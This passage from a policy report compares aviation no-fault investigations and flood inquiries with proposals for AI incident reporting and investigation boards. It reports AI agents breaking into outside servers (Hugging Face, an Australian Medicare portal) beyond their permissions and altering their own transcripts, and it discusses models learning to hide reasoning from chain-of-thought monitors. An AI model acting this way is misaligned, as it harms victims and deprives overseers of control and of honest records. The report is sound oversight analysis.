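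A court will seldom find someone like Marratier at an AI company. Staff change teams often, and several groups may shape a model's training without any being responsible for the result. If lawmakers want to hold a system's designers to account, they need to assign the duty to a named post before anything goes wrong.

### How no-fault investigation works

The model for no-fault investigation comes from Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which countries signed in Chicago in 1944. Annex 13 sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. An investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Police may still prosecute pilots or airlines, and families may sue them, but the safety investigation must be separate from those proceedings.

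Annex 13 also protects some investigation records, including witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and private medical information. Other authorities may use them only if a court or another designated body decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to the current investigation and future ones.

In 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, England, killing 11 people. The police asked the High Court for what the pilot had told accident investigators, and in 2016 the court had to strike that balance. It refused to release the interviews because doing so would make pilots speak less freely to investigators in future. But it gave the police the cockpit film, which would show the same thing whether or not the pilot feared prison. A jury acquitted the pilot in 2019.

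In the United States, federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. The Board's regulations interpret this law more narrowly than its wording suggests.

| Material | Use in a US damages suit |
|---|---|
| The Board's report, with its conclusions and probable cause | Not admissible |
| Investigators' factual reports | Admissible |
| An investigator's testimony | Facts only, normally given outside the courtroom |
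| Cockpit voice recording | A judge may allow limited use, under a confidentiality order |

A family suing an airline can thus use the facts the Board collected but must hire its own experts to interpret them. The Board does not have to write its conclusions with a jury in mind. The ban covers only civil suits for damages, so it does not protect anyone from prosecution.

In the United States, safety and criminal investigations can run at the same time. The Board's investigation normally has priority over those of other federal agencies, which may still conduct their own. If the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, concludes that someone may have caused the accident through an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead. After El Faro sank, the Coast Guard investigated alongside the Board and recommended civil penalties against the ship's owner.

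Both kinds of investigation have already examined one accident involving an automated system, and they focused on different people. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking at her phone. The Board gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety management and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

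Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She did lapse, but Uber had designed her job so that one person monitored a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people are known to do badly. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as a car's bodywork absorbs a crash. The public knows about Uber's part in the crash mainly because of the safety report.

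### Liability for AI agents

Alabama and California have subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. California opened its investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. By the end of September, OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations. Subpoenas can obtain documents that METR had no power to demand, but state attorneys general collect evidence to decide whether to take a company to court, and OpenAI's lawyers will advise its staff with that in mind.

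It is less clear what law OpenAI or anyone else would have broken. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, reported in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm said that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, because legislators wrote that standard for human perpetrators. If an agent breaks into a server against the wishes of the company responsible for it, the company has not obviously intended the break-in. Ohm pointed to consumer protection law and to tort law, under which people can sue for harm, and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

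Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, planned a narrower bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also confirm that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Most of his fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

The choice between recklessness and strict liability affects how much investigators will learn. To prove recklessness, a victim generally has to show that the company knew of a serious risk and carried on anyway. The most useful evidence is an internal warning that managers ignored, such as the alert of 27 June, so the company has a reason to discourage staff from writing warnings down. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whatever it knew, so a written warning does less to worsen its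 legal position. It may even want more warnings, since each one could help it prevent harm it would have to pay for.

This makes strict liability look better for learning, but it has problems. A company that pays for every break-in by its agents has more reason to hide that an agent was responsible. Internal warnings could still matter if a court was considering punitive damages. And small developers might be unable to pay or to find an insurer. Strict liability still seems the better rule for harm to outsiders, such as Hugging Face, who never agreed to the risk and can't inspect the agent.

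The Hugging Face attack was a fairly simple case, because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and designed the tests. Ordinary commercial use involves more parties. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent that a software firm supplied and that runs on another company's model. An employee asks the agent to find out what a rival charges, and it guesses a password and copies the rival's confidential price list.

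| Party | What it controlled | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training and built-in limits | Its own tests had shown the model guessing passwords, and it told nobody |
| Software firm that deployed the agent | Tools, permissions and monitoring | It let the agent log in to any website when the task needed only public pages |
| Outside evaluator | Tests before release | It vouched for the agent's respect for passwords after a handful of trials |
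| Employee who used the agent | The instruction | The request was for prices that the rival had not published |

All four can blame each other, and each may have a point. The employee is the easiest to blame because they touched the system last, but they usually know the least about what the agent might do, while the developer probably knows the most. One solution is to let the victim recover the full loss from any legally responsible party, which can then pursue the others for their shares. Some American states already do this for other injuries. Under this rule, the rival company would not have to work out how someone else's model was trained before being compensated.

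Liability rules for evaluators need more care. If missing one dangerous behaviour could ruin a small nonprofit, it would probably stop testing, and everyone would know less about dangerous behaviours. An evaluator should be liable for dishonest reports, and perhaps for grossly careless ones, but a developer should not be able to pass on its own liability by hiring an evaluator. Hawley's proposal, as Roll Call describes it, concerns only developers and users.

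### Whose statements need protection

A model can't be punished or deterred as an official can. Its developer can retrain or delete it, and a court might order that, but the prospect of a trial doesn't worry a model. Deleting it may prevent another attack, but gives victims little satisfaction and destroys the best evidence. Investigators don't need to promise an agent immunity before reading its transcripts.

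Training can still teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, much as fear can silence a witness. This happened in Baker and colleagues' research on cheating. A developer that uses an incident's transcripts to train such thoughts out of its next model may therefore leave future investigators with less evidence. It would do better to change the conditions that rewarded the behaviour.

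The argument about silence applies fully to the people who built and supervised the model. Companies' responses to computer security breaches suggest what to expect. Woods and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 specialists and found that lawyers directing these responses often advised investigators not to write formal reports or record the steps needed to fix the problem, and restricted access to any documents that did exist. The lawyers did this to protect their clients from lawsuits, but it kept other companies from learning from the breaches.

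OpenAI's staff have more immediate reasons for caution. Duball reports that one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had been its point of contact with METR and Redwood Research. METR's investigators also interviewed OpenAI researchers, and no law like the aviation rules seems to stop a state attorney general from demanding the interview notes. An engineer who understands this might describe the agents' behaviour freely but say much less about who decided to resume the evaluations, which is what outsiders know least about.

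The Shoreham ruling suggests that prosecutors and victims should be able to get the transcripts, security alerts, permission settings and code from an AI incident, which are like the cockpit film. What employees tell a safety investigator should stay out of court, as the pilot's statements did, unless the employees lie. Emails and chat messages between staff are a harder case, because courts should have these factual records from the time, but people will write less if they know a court may read them. Strict liability would reduce, but not remove, the pressure on staff to keep warnings out of their messages.

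This kind of protection can make prosecution harder, because a protected interview will occasionally contain the clearest proof that a manager knew about a danger and ignored it. Prosecutors will then have to prove it some other way. That could have been impossible in the Ahr valley, where so many of the night's events went unrecorded. It should usually be easier at an AI company, if the company has kept its logs.

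## What becomes of the recommendations

An inquiry into a flood has to rely on its recommendations to prepare people for the next one, but it can hardly ever order anyone to follow them. In Britain, an inquiry's chair can compel a minister to testify but has no power over what the minister does once the report is out. Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called that period "a bit of a Wild West" at a House of Lords hearing, transcribed in the Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024).

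### Four stages

Governments like to announce that they have accepted or acted on every recommendation. Those words can describe very different amounts of progress.

| Stage | What it means | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The government has promised to do what the inquiry asked | The official response |
| Accepted in principle | The government agrees with the aim but has not committed itself to the method, the cost or a date | The official response, read carefully |
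| Carried out | The new law, equipment, staff or procedure exists | An inspection or, more often, the responsible agency's word |
| Shown to work | The change does its job under realistic conditions | An exercise, or a later disaster compared with what would probably have happened without the change |

A government can carry out a recommendation in full without making people safer, so a tally of completed recommendations can count ones that didn't help as successes. An inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria after the Ash Wednesday bushfires of 1983 recommended putting a minister in charge of disaster coordination, and the state changed its law to do so. After the Black Saturday fires killed 173 people in 2009, a royal commission recommended moving the role from the minister to the chief of police.

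Tallies have other problems. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018) examined the British government's replies to 620 recommendations from eight inquiries. The government had accepted 45 per cent, accepted a further 33 per cent with qualifications, rejected 7 per cent and given no clear answer on the rest. The acceptance rate is therefore either 45 or 78 per cent, depending on whether qualified acceptance counts. The percentages also depend heavily on the response to one inquiry, into failings at a hospital trust in Mid Staffordshire, which made 290 of the 620 recommendations. The inquiry into the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko made only one.

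A tally also counts every recommendation equally, whether it calls for a leaflet or a flood wall. If a council is told to print nine leaflets and build one wall, and prints only the leaflets, it has carried out 90 per cent of its recommendations.

It also matters who decides that a recommendation has been completed. After the New South Wales bushfire inquiry of 2020, the agency responsible for a recommendation did the work and then submitted its own claim for closure to the premier's department, according to the NSW Government (2023). The state's emergency services minister later said the government had "acted on every recommendation", and added that some long-term work would take time to complete (NSW Government). That wording would also cover a recommendation for which an agency had only held a first planning meeting.

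### What the large studies can and cannot show

In *Analysis of inquiry recommendations on natural hazards and disaster risk reduction*, Dance, McNeilly Smith and colleagues (2025) updated a database for Natural Hazards Research Australia, a publicly funded research centre. The database now holds 4,833 recommendations from 348 Australian inquiries. They sorted the recommendations by theme, and the most common was "doctrine, standards and reform", with 841. Another 243, about one in twenty of the total, were about how to learn from disasters, covering inquiries, after-action reviews and the management of lessons.

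Flood inquiries focused more than others on land-use planning, building codes and insurance. Recommendations about warnings were especially common after floods and cyclones. Inquiries into a single disaster focused more on the emergency response, while those with a wider remit concentrated on who is responsible for what. Terms of reference visibly affected the recommendations. A Senate committee asked mainly about the disaster workforce directed 90 per cent of its recommendations at how agencies are organised and who is responsible. Only six recommendations in the database are labelled "climate change", partly because the coders could give each recommendation only one label.

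The database doesn't record whether anyone carried out the recommendations, and Dance and colleagues leave that question to future research. So the same advice could recur after successive floods for at least three reasons. Governments may have ignored it. They may have followed it and found it wasn't enough. Or it may concern something that goes wrong in every large disaster however well people prepare, such as communication between agencies.

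Many political scientists favour the first explanation. Stark quotes two who think most commission reports end up in "the dustbin", but he found that this view rested largely on single cases, secondary sources and anecdote. He studied four inquiries, into the SARS outbreak in Ontario, the English floods of 2007, the Black Saturday fires and the Christchurch earthquake of 2010. After each one, governments introduced reforms that people later credited with improving the response to a similar crisis. For example, a bushfire destroyed 116 houses at Wye River and Separation Creek in Victoria in 2015, but residents had received clear warnings and left, and nobody died.

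This is good evidence that inquiries can work, though it can't show how often they do. Stark chose inquiries whose reforms a later crisis had tested, and all four followed traumatic events that governments could not easily ignore. Most of his interviewees had worked on the inquiries or helped carry out their recommendations, and only about 15 were outside experts. He found that the inquiries rarely challenged the goals and values behind a policy. Their staff preferred practical proposals because these were harder to shelve. A high rate of implementation may therefore partly reflect how modest the recommendations were.

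### Two British reports that changed the warnings

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm surge drowned 307 people in England. The sea broke through in Lincolnshire in the early evening and reached Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, after midnight. Almost 60 people died on the island. People farther north had known of the danger for hours, but no organisation had the job of passing a warning down the coast.

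The government appointed a committee under Lord Waverley, a former Home Secretary. In July 1953 its interim report recommended a warning system for the east coast, and the service was running by the next winter. The committee also wanted a barrier or similar structure across the Thames, which London got in 1982.

The same committee made both proposals after the same disaster, so the committee's prestige can't explain why one took months to carry out and the other almost three decades. The warning service could use existing tide gauges, telephones and forecasters. The barrier needed a lot of money, new engineering and an opening wide enough for ships.

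On 5 December 2013 another surge struck, and at several places on the east coast the water rose higher than in 1953. Forecasters predicted it days ahead, the authorities evacuated thousands of people, and nobody is known to have drowned on the English coast. The warning service deserves only part of the credit, because England by then also had the Thames Barrier, higher sea walls and far better computers, but it clearly did a job that nobody had been doing in 1953.

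The Flood Forecasting Centre, one of the forecasting bodies at work that night, had come out of a later inquiry. Floods in the summer of 2007 killed 13 people in England and damaged about 55,000 homes and businesses. Sir Michael Pitt, who led the inquiry, made 92 recommendations in June 2008. One was that the Environment Agency, which monitors rivers, and the Met Office should forecast floods through a joint centre. The centre opened in April 2009.

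Everyone Stark interviewed in Britain linked the Pitt Review to better flood mapping, forecasting or warning. An Environment Agency official recalled looking at a satellite image in the winter of 2013–14 for a storm the official was already preparing for, and not finding it because it had not yet formed. The same official told Stark that the agency and the Met Office would probably not have been so bold if each had reviewed only its own performance in 2007. The 1987 storm enquiry, in which the Met Office examined its own forecasts, mostly led to better forecasting tools.

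Pitt tried to make his recommendations hard to refuse. His team costed them and supplied a guide to implementing them. He asked for a published action plan, a named director in the environment department to oversee it, and regular progress updates. The department issued updates in June and December 2009 and a final one in January 2012. These were useful, but the department was largely assessing its own work and its colleagues'. Pitt had also wanted clear rules on who would own and maintain drainage systems that slow rainwater down. Parliament passed such rules in 2010, but in January 2023, eleven years after the final update, ministers were still promising to bring them into force in England.

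### New South Wales after 2022

Floods killed 13 people in New South Wales between late February and early April 2022 and left 4,055 properties uninhabitable. The state's independent inquiry made 28 recommendations that year. The NSW Government's *2022 NSW Flood Inquiry* page shows that the government supported six outright and 22 "in principle", although SBS News titled its report *NSW government accepts all 28 recommendations of flood inquiry report*. In neighbouring Victoria, which also flooded that October, the government fully supported 16 of 73 recommendations and another 43 in principle, according to the Loddon Herald's *government responds to flood inquiry full support to just 16 points*.

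The six recommendations that New South Wales supported outright included a single app for disaster warnings, which the government promised by the end of 2022 (iTnews' *NSW promises 'HazardWatch' app by end of 2022*). The state now has an app, Hazards Near Me, that covers floods as well as fires. The state also created a permanent Reconstruction Authority, as the inquiry had recommended.

Moving people off the floodplain has gone much more slowly. In May 2026 the Audit Office of NSW published *The Resilient Homes and Resilient Lands Programs*, a report on two programmes with a combined budget of A$980 million in the Northern Rivers, the worst-hit region.

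| Measure | Target | Done by 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes bought back from their owners | 1,345, later cut to 1,000 | 793 |
| Homes raised or rebuilt to withstand floods | 420, later increased to 600 | 54 |
| New homes or building lots | 4,382 | None |

The buybacks show how much a percentage can depend on the target. The same number of buybacks was 59 per cent of the old target of 1,345 and 79 per cent of the new, lower one. The Authority had reasons for the change, since the money would not cover 1,345 buybacks and local people wanted more of it spent on strengthening homes. But a reader who sees only the newer percentage would not know that the target had been lowered.

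A completed buyback is stronger evidence of a benefit than most completed recommendations, because a family that leaves a floodplain is immediately safer unless it moves to another one. But the auditor found that the new land had not made up for the housing the buybacks removed, and people who can't find another home may stay where they are.

The Recovery Minister, Janelle Saffin, said that nobody in Australia had tried a programme like this at such a scale and that thousands of people were now out of harm's way, according to Ballina News Daily's *Minister rejects ‘bombshell’ tag as flood recovery fallout deepens* (2026). Her point about scale was fair, but the auditor found that officials had launched both programmes without a business case or detailed timelines. Responsibility had also passed from one agency to another during the work. Kate FitzGerald, the Authority's chief executive, took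 full responsibility for the findings.

The government accepted all five of the auditor's recommendations. In July, a parliamentary committee that had examined the Authority's response to a different flood made 23 more (News Of The Area, 2026).

### Valencia's next big storm

In late September 2025, eleven months after the Valencia flood, the remains of Hurricane Gabrielle approached the same coast. This time the regional government sent an alert to people's phones before the storm arrived.

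The alert shows that officials could use the system early and were willing to, so technical obstacles can't fully explain the delay in 2024. But it doesn't show that an inquiry's recommendations caused the change. An official who had seen Salomé Pradas become a criminal suspect over a late alert had a strong reason to send the next one early, whatever any report recommended.

This was not a hard test either, because forecasters had given plenty of notice and the storm was much weaker than the one in 2024. A harder test would be a ravine that fills from rain far upstream while the sky over the towns is clear, as the Poyo did. Officials would have to combine river data with calls from other places and interrupt any meeting under way. It is also unclear whether officials will act as quickly in ten years, after a run of false alarms.

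A single timely alert is encouraging, but the region could find out more by recording how it handled every serious storm, including those for which it sent no alert.

### What helps a recommendation survive

The Black Saturday commission recommended an independent monitor to report on whether the government was carrying out the commission's other recommendations. Neil Comrie did this job for four years and reported annually to the Victorian parliament. In 2024 he explained his method to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee. He wanted the government to accept each recommendation formally and split it into separate actions, since one recommendation can contain three or four. Each action then needed a named person responsible for it and a firm deadline. His reports were public, and the press covered them closely.

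Comrie also refused to take written assurances on trust. One agency reported that its new emergency control centres were installed and ready. He sent staff to look at one, and they found the equipment there but not installed. He said the agency's attitude changed dramatically after he reported this.

That inspection is the best piece of evidence for having an outside monitor, because it caught a false report that a review of documents alone would have accepted. His wider claim, that monitoring made agencies carry out more of the work, is plausible but rests mainly on his own account. Victoria's government might have acted without a monitor, because 173 people had just died.

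The evidence on the other conditions is weaker. Northern Rivers officials had plenty of money but little early planning, so money alone is not enough. They also told the federal government that they would spend the first A$800 million by June 2024, and later got that deadline extended to June 2027. The Flood Forecasting Centre had willing owners in two established agencies, but it was also a much easier project than finding land for thousands of homes. Governments tend to give clear owners and deadlines to the recommendations they already intend to carry out, so the owners and deadlines may explain little of those recommendations' success.

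A government could get better evidence cheaply by sending an inspector to check a random sample of the recommendations that agencies have marked as complete. The share of false or exaggerated claims in the sample would give a fair idea of how far to trust the rest.

British governments have only recently begun to keep a proper public list of inquiry recommendations. The National Audit Office could easily find information on progress for only four of the eight inquiries, and nobody in government or Parliament was responsible for tracking the results. Parliamentary committees had followed up only six of 68 inquiries since 1990, according to a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2025). In July 2025 the government launched UK Government's *Public Inquiries* (2025), an online record of recommendations made since 2024. Its page on the Grenfell Tower fire, UK Government's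 *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025), lets readers search recommendations by who is responsible for them and separates full acceptance from acceptance in principle. This is an improvement, but the government still writes the updates, and the housing ministry, MHCLG, has called the monitoring of inquiry recommendations "currently insufficient".

### A respected board that still cannot compel

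The US National Transportation Safety Board has a much better system for following up. The Department of Transportation must reply to each of the Board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The Board then decides whether the reply is good enough, and it can close a recommendation with the public verdict "unacceptable action". Recipients have acted on roughly four in five of its recommendations.

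Even so, the Board can only recommend. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. A year later the Board published its findings with about 50 recommendations. It called for more aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, which it had urged for well over a decade.

The Senate had unanimously passed a bill to require this in December 2025. In February 2026 most members of the House of Representatives voted for it, but the procedure required a two-thirds majority, which the bill narrowly missed after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The leaders of the House committees had their own bill, which the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, criticised for doing less than the Board had recommended. Homendy could testify, write letters and speak alongside bereaved families, but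 she could not vote on the legislation.

There is a decent case for leaving governments free to reject an inquiry's recommendations. Investigators know what caused one accident, but they don't have to find the money for changes or weigh other uses for it. The Black Saturday commission wanted Victoria to replace large numbers of power lines, and the government at first refused, partly because of the cost. An elected government should be able to refuse, but it should have to do so publicly and give reasons that people can examine after the next accident.

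### Who has checked the AI companies' repairs?

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI largely chose its own remedies, which METR had no mandate to assess. The first stage, acceptance, was easy because the ideas were mostly OpenAI's own. The table lists the main changes and checks that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, and what was publicly known about them in early December 2026.

| Change or check | Confirmation from outside the company |
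|---|---|
| OpenAI rebuilt the software repository that its agents had misused, with new restrictions | None known |
| OpenAI expanded its monitoring of agents' chains of thought | One person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing its monitoring of its own agents |
| OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | None known |
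| Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more break-ins as serious as the four it had found | None yet; METR does not appear to have reported |

OpenAI also described new safety measures to an Australian parliamentary committee after the breach of the Australian health portal. This was still the company's own account, although a parliament is harder to mislead than the readers of a company blog.

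The monitoring system has therefore had the most outside scrutiny. Testing the monitor can show whether it notices bad behaviour, but not whether a tired engineer will stop a valuable experiment when the alarm goes off at 3 a.m. On 27 June, people made the decision to carry on.

An inspector with Comrie's approach could check this fairly easily. With the agreement of a few senior people, the inspector could set off a realistic alert without telling the on-call staff and time how long they take to pause the work. The inspector could also test whether agents can rewrite their own logs by having a harmless agent with ordinary permissions try it. Neither test requires reading the company's most valuable secrets, so confidentiality is a poor reason to refuse.

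Comrie had no power to compel organisations outside government, and he told the Lords that press coverage was a powerful way to get them to act. That might work on AI companies, which care about their reputations, but reporters need something specific. "OpenAI has not let anyone test its 30-minute rule" would be a story if a monitor published it every six months, but nobody currently has that job.

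### Advice that outlives the model

The 26 British inquiries that the National Audit Office counted took 40 months on average. A flood inquiry can take that long and still be of some use, because the river will still be there. Ireton, a legal scholar, warns that when inquiries take too long, policies and institutions may have changed and the recommendations lose much of their use. In AI this could happen within a few months. A detailed proposal for retraining the model that attacked Hugging Face would be of little use to a company that had already replaced it.

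Investigators can publish urgent recommendations early, as Waverley did. In the inquiries that the National Audit Office examined closely, writing the report took about 45 per cent of the time, or roughly 18 months of an average inquiry. Investigators could probably have published much of the practical advice before finishing the report.

Investigators can also aim their recommendations at what will outlast the model, because the next one will probably run on many of the same computers, with similar permissions, under the same managers. Keeping logs where agents can't change them, for example, would be good advice for any model. Waverley's warning service lasted for similar reasons. He wanted someone to watch for surges and warn the coast, which was as useful with supercomputers as it had been with tide gauges and telephones.

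Advice this general can easily become vague, however, and a company can accept "isolate agents properly" in principle without changing anything. So each lasting aim needs a specific test that the company repeats for every new model. For example, investigators could turn the Hugging Face attack into a standard exercise with some impossible tasks, a place where agents could leave each other messages, and a tempting but fake outside server. The company would run this exercise on each new model before giving its agents similar freedom.

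Showing that attacks are rare takes many runs. Suppose a new model goes through the exercise 300 times and never attacks the server. By a common rule of thumb, the true attack rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by 300, or 1 per cent. If the company then runs 10,000 agents under the same conditions, as many as 100 might attack. To lower that upper limit to about one agent, the company would need 30,000 runs without an attack. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, but the agents in July were influencing one another.

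A fixed test also becomes less useful over time, since developers may train later models, deliberately or not, to pass it. Somebody outside the company should therefore change the details each time and keep some versions secret. The recommendation should also carry a review date, so that people replace the exercise with a better one if it no longer detects anything.

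## Reporting rules and proposed investigation boards for AI

A government can order an inquiry into a flood without waiting for someone to report it. Before it can order one into an AI incident, someone has to notice that an agent did something it shouldn't have, work out whose agent it was, and tell a person outside the company. Automated monitoring often fails at the first step. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitoring tools reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

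Sometimes the victim notices first. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced five days later that it was responsible, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Australian government, unlike Hugging Face, apparently did not know that it had been attacked.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that OpenAI learned of the breach in August. According to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government email inbox. OpenAI publicly confirmed the breach on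 23 September.

At least ten weeks therefore passed between the breach and the email. At first, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that part of the delay, because deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. The remedy for that part is better monitoring. A deadline could have shortened the time OpenAI then took to tell the government. Under a 15-day limit, the email would have been late if OpenAI had learned of the breach before 26 August.

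The choice of inbox was also poor, because someone who emails a general inbox can't tell whether anyone responsible has read the message. The river authority had a similar problem during the Valencia flood, when it emailed its warning about the Poyo ravine to people busy in a meeting. A government that wants prompt reports should publish a contact who is on duty at all hours, and the company should have to keep trying until that person confirms receipt.

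Ordinary data breach laws are poorly suited to break-ins by AI agents because they usually require the organisation that held the data to tell regulators and the people affected. The agent's developer may be the only one who knows about the break-in, so the developer should be required to tell the victim.

After the Medicare breach, Australia's prime minister promised an inquiry that would consider criminal charges, and a parliamentary committee has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. By November the government was planning tougher rules for AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor, which makes it a useful test of reporting rules, since most of them depend on how much harm an incident did.

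### Three laws and their deadlines

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that require some AI developers to report serious incidents.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
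| Who receives the report | National regulators | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| In force in early December 2026? | Barely, because the EU has moved to delay most of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

Some incidents have shorter deadlines. Sidhu and colleagues explain that Article 73 allows ten days to report a death and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU also lets a provider send an incomplete first report and fill in the details later, which is sensible because a company that must explain everything at once has an excuse to wait.

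Since August 2025, a separate EU rule has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, suggests reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model within five days. The EU reporting duty is the European rule most likely to cover an incident like those of 2026, but it does not clearly extend to models that a company has never put on the market.

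All three laws exclude most near misses. Article 73 leaves them out entirely. The definition that California and New York share counts an agent's escape, or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), only if someone dies or is injured. An earlier version of New York's law tied reporting to even larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

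The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside all three laws because it injured nobody. Even if California's law had applied, the report would have gone to the state's government, not Australia's. The Hugging Face attack is less clear. California's deception clause might apply, because some of the agents altered their own transcripts and the ExploitGym exercises were designed to test hacking, not to provoke deception. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove without the transcripts.

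A better trigger for reporting would be unauthorised access. If an agent gets into a computer system that its developer has no permission to use, the developer should have to report it to the government and to the system's owner, whatever the damage. An engineer can apply that rule quickly, without estimating the risk of catastrophe. The rule would not cover agents that break out of a test environment but stay inside the company's network, as OpenAI's did in June. Those cases could go into a confidential register, summarised every few months.

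### A board that embarrassed Microsoft

Reports are of limited use if nobody has the job of investigating them. For three years the United States had a body that investigated computer security incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members came from government agencies and from technology and security companies. They had other jobs and met when there was something to review.

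The board completed three reviews. The first, in 2022, was about a flaw in Log4j, free software that many companies had built into their products. The second, in 2023, was about Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers who broke into large companies with fairly simple tricks. The third, in April 2024, was about a Chinese group that had stolen a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of senior American officials. The board concluded that this intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

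The Microsoft review shows what an outside investigator can add even when the company cooperates. In September 2023 Microsoft published a theory about how the hackers got the key. It later realised that it had no evidence for part of this theory, but customers had no way to find that out themselves. Microsoft corrected the published account only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

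The board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies agreeing to talk. Microsoft agreed, perhaps because it sells a lot of software to the government, but a company with less government business might have refused.

The members' employers also raised concerns about conflicts of interest. A security company can profit from a report that damages a rival, and the board's deputy chair was an executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft. Another member stood in for her during the Microsoft review. The government members had conflicts too. Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies, but the board reviewed Log4j instead and never returned to SolarWinds. Senators examined the board's record at a January 2024 hearing, published as *The Cyber Safety Review Board: Expectations, Outcomes, and Enduring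 Questions* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2024).

In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. They never finished investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. A president had created the board by executive order, so the next administration could dismiss its members by letter.

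The department had foreseen some of these weaknesses. In 2023 it asked Congress to establish the board in law, but Congress did not pass the bill. The proposed text, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* from the department's cybersecurity agency (CISA), is still the most detailed American model for such a body.

### The bills of 2026

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September 2026. Johnson reports that the president would nominate its five members, subject to Senate approval. They would serve five years, and no party could hold more than three seats. The board could subpoena witnesses and would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also examine gaps in regulation and near misses, which the bill describes as hacks that were "narrowly averted". It would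 not assign legal fault or liability. It is the American proposal closest to a transport safety board.

A second proposal followed on 18 November, when *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that members of both parties wanted a cyber and AI review board after a series of technology outages. Support from both parties matters because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, but it doesn't guarantee wider support. The Great American AI Act, a draft from a Republican and a Democrat, drew opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour, according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The most important question about the November bill is whether the board could compel evidence, since the previous review board could not.

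Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July. Its AI Risk Board would develop tests for dangerous capabilities and write best practices, such as standard formats for the documents that describe a model, but it would not conduct investigations. Incidents would go into a separate public database run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards.

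Warner's bill defines a safety incident much more broadly than California's law does. The definition covers any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, so it includes near misses. But reporting would be voluntary under the bill, whereas California's law can compel it. NIST would have to identify the cause of each incident it considered for the database, but would have no power to demand evidence.

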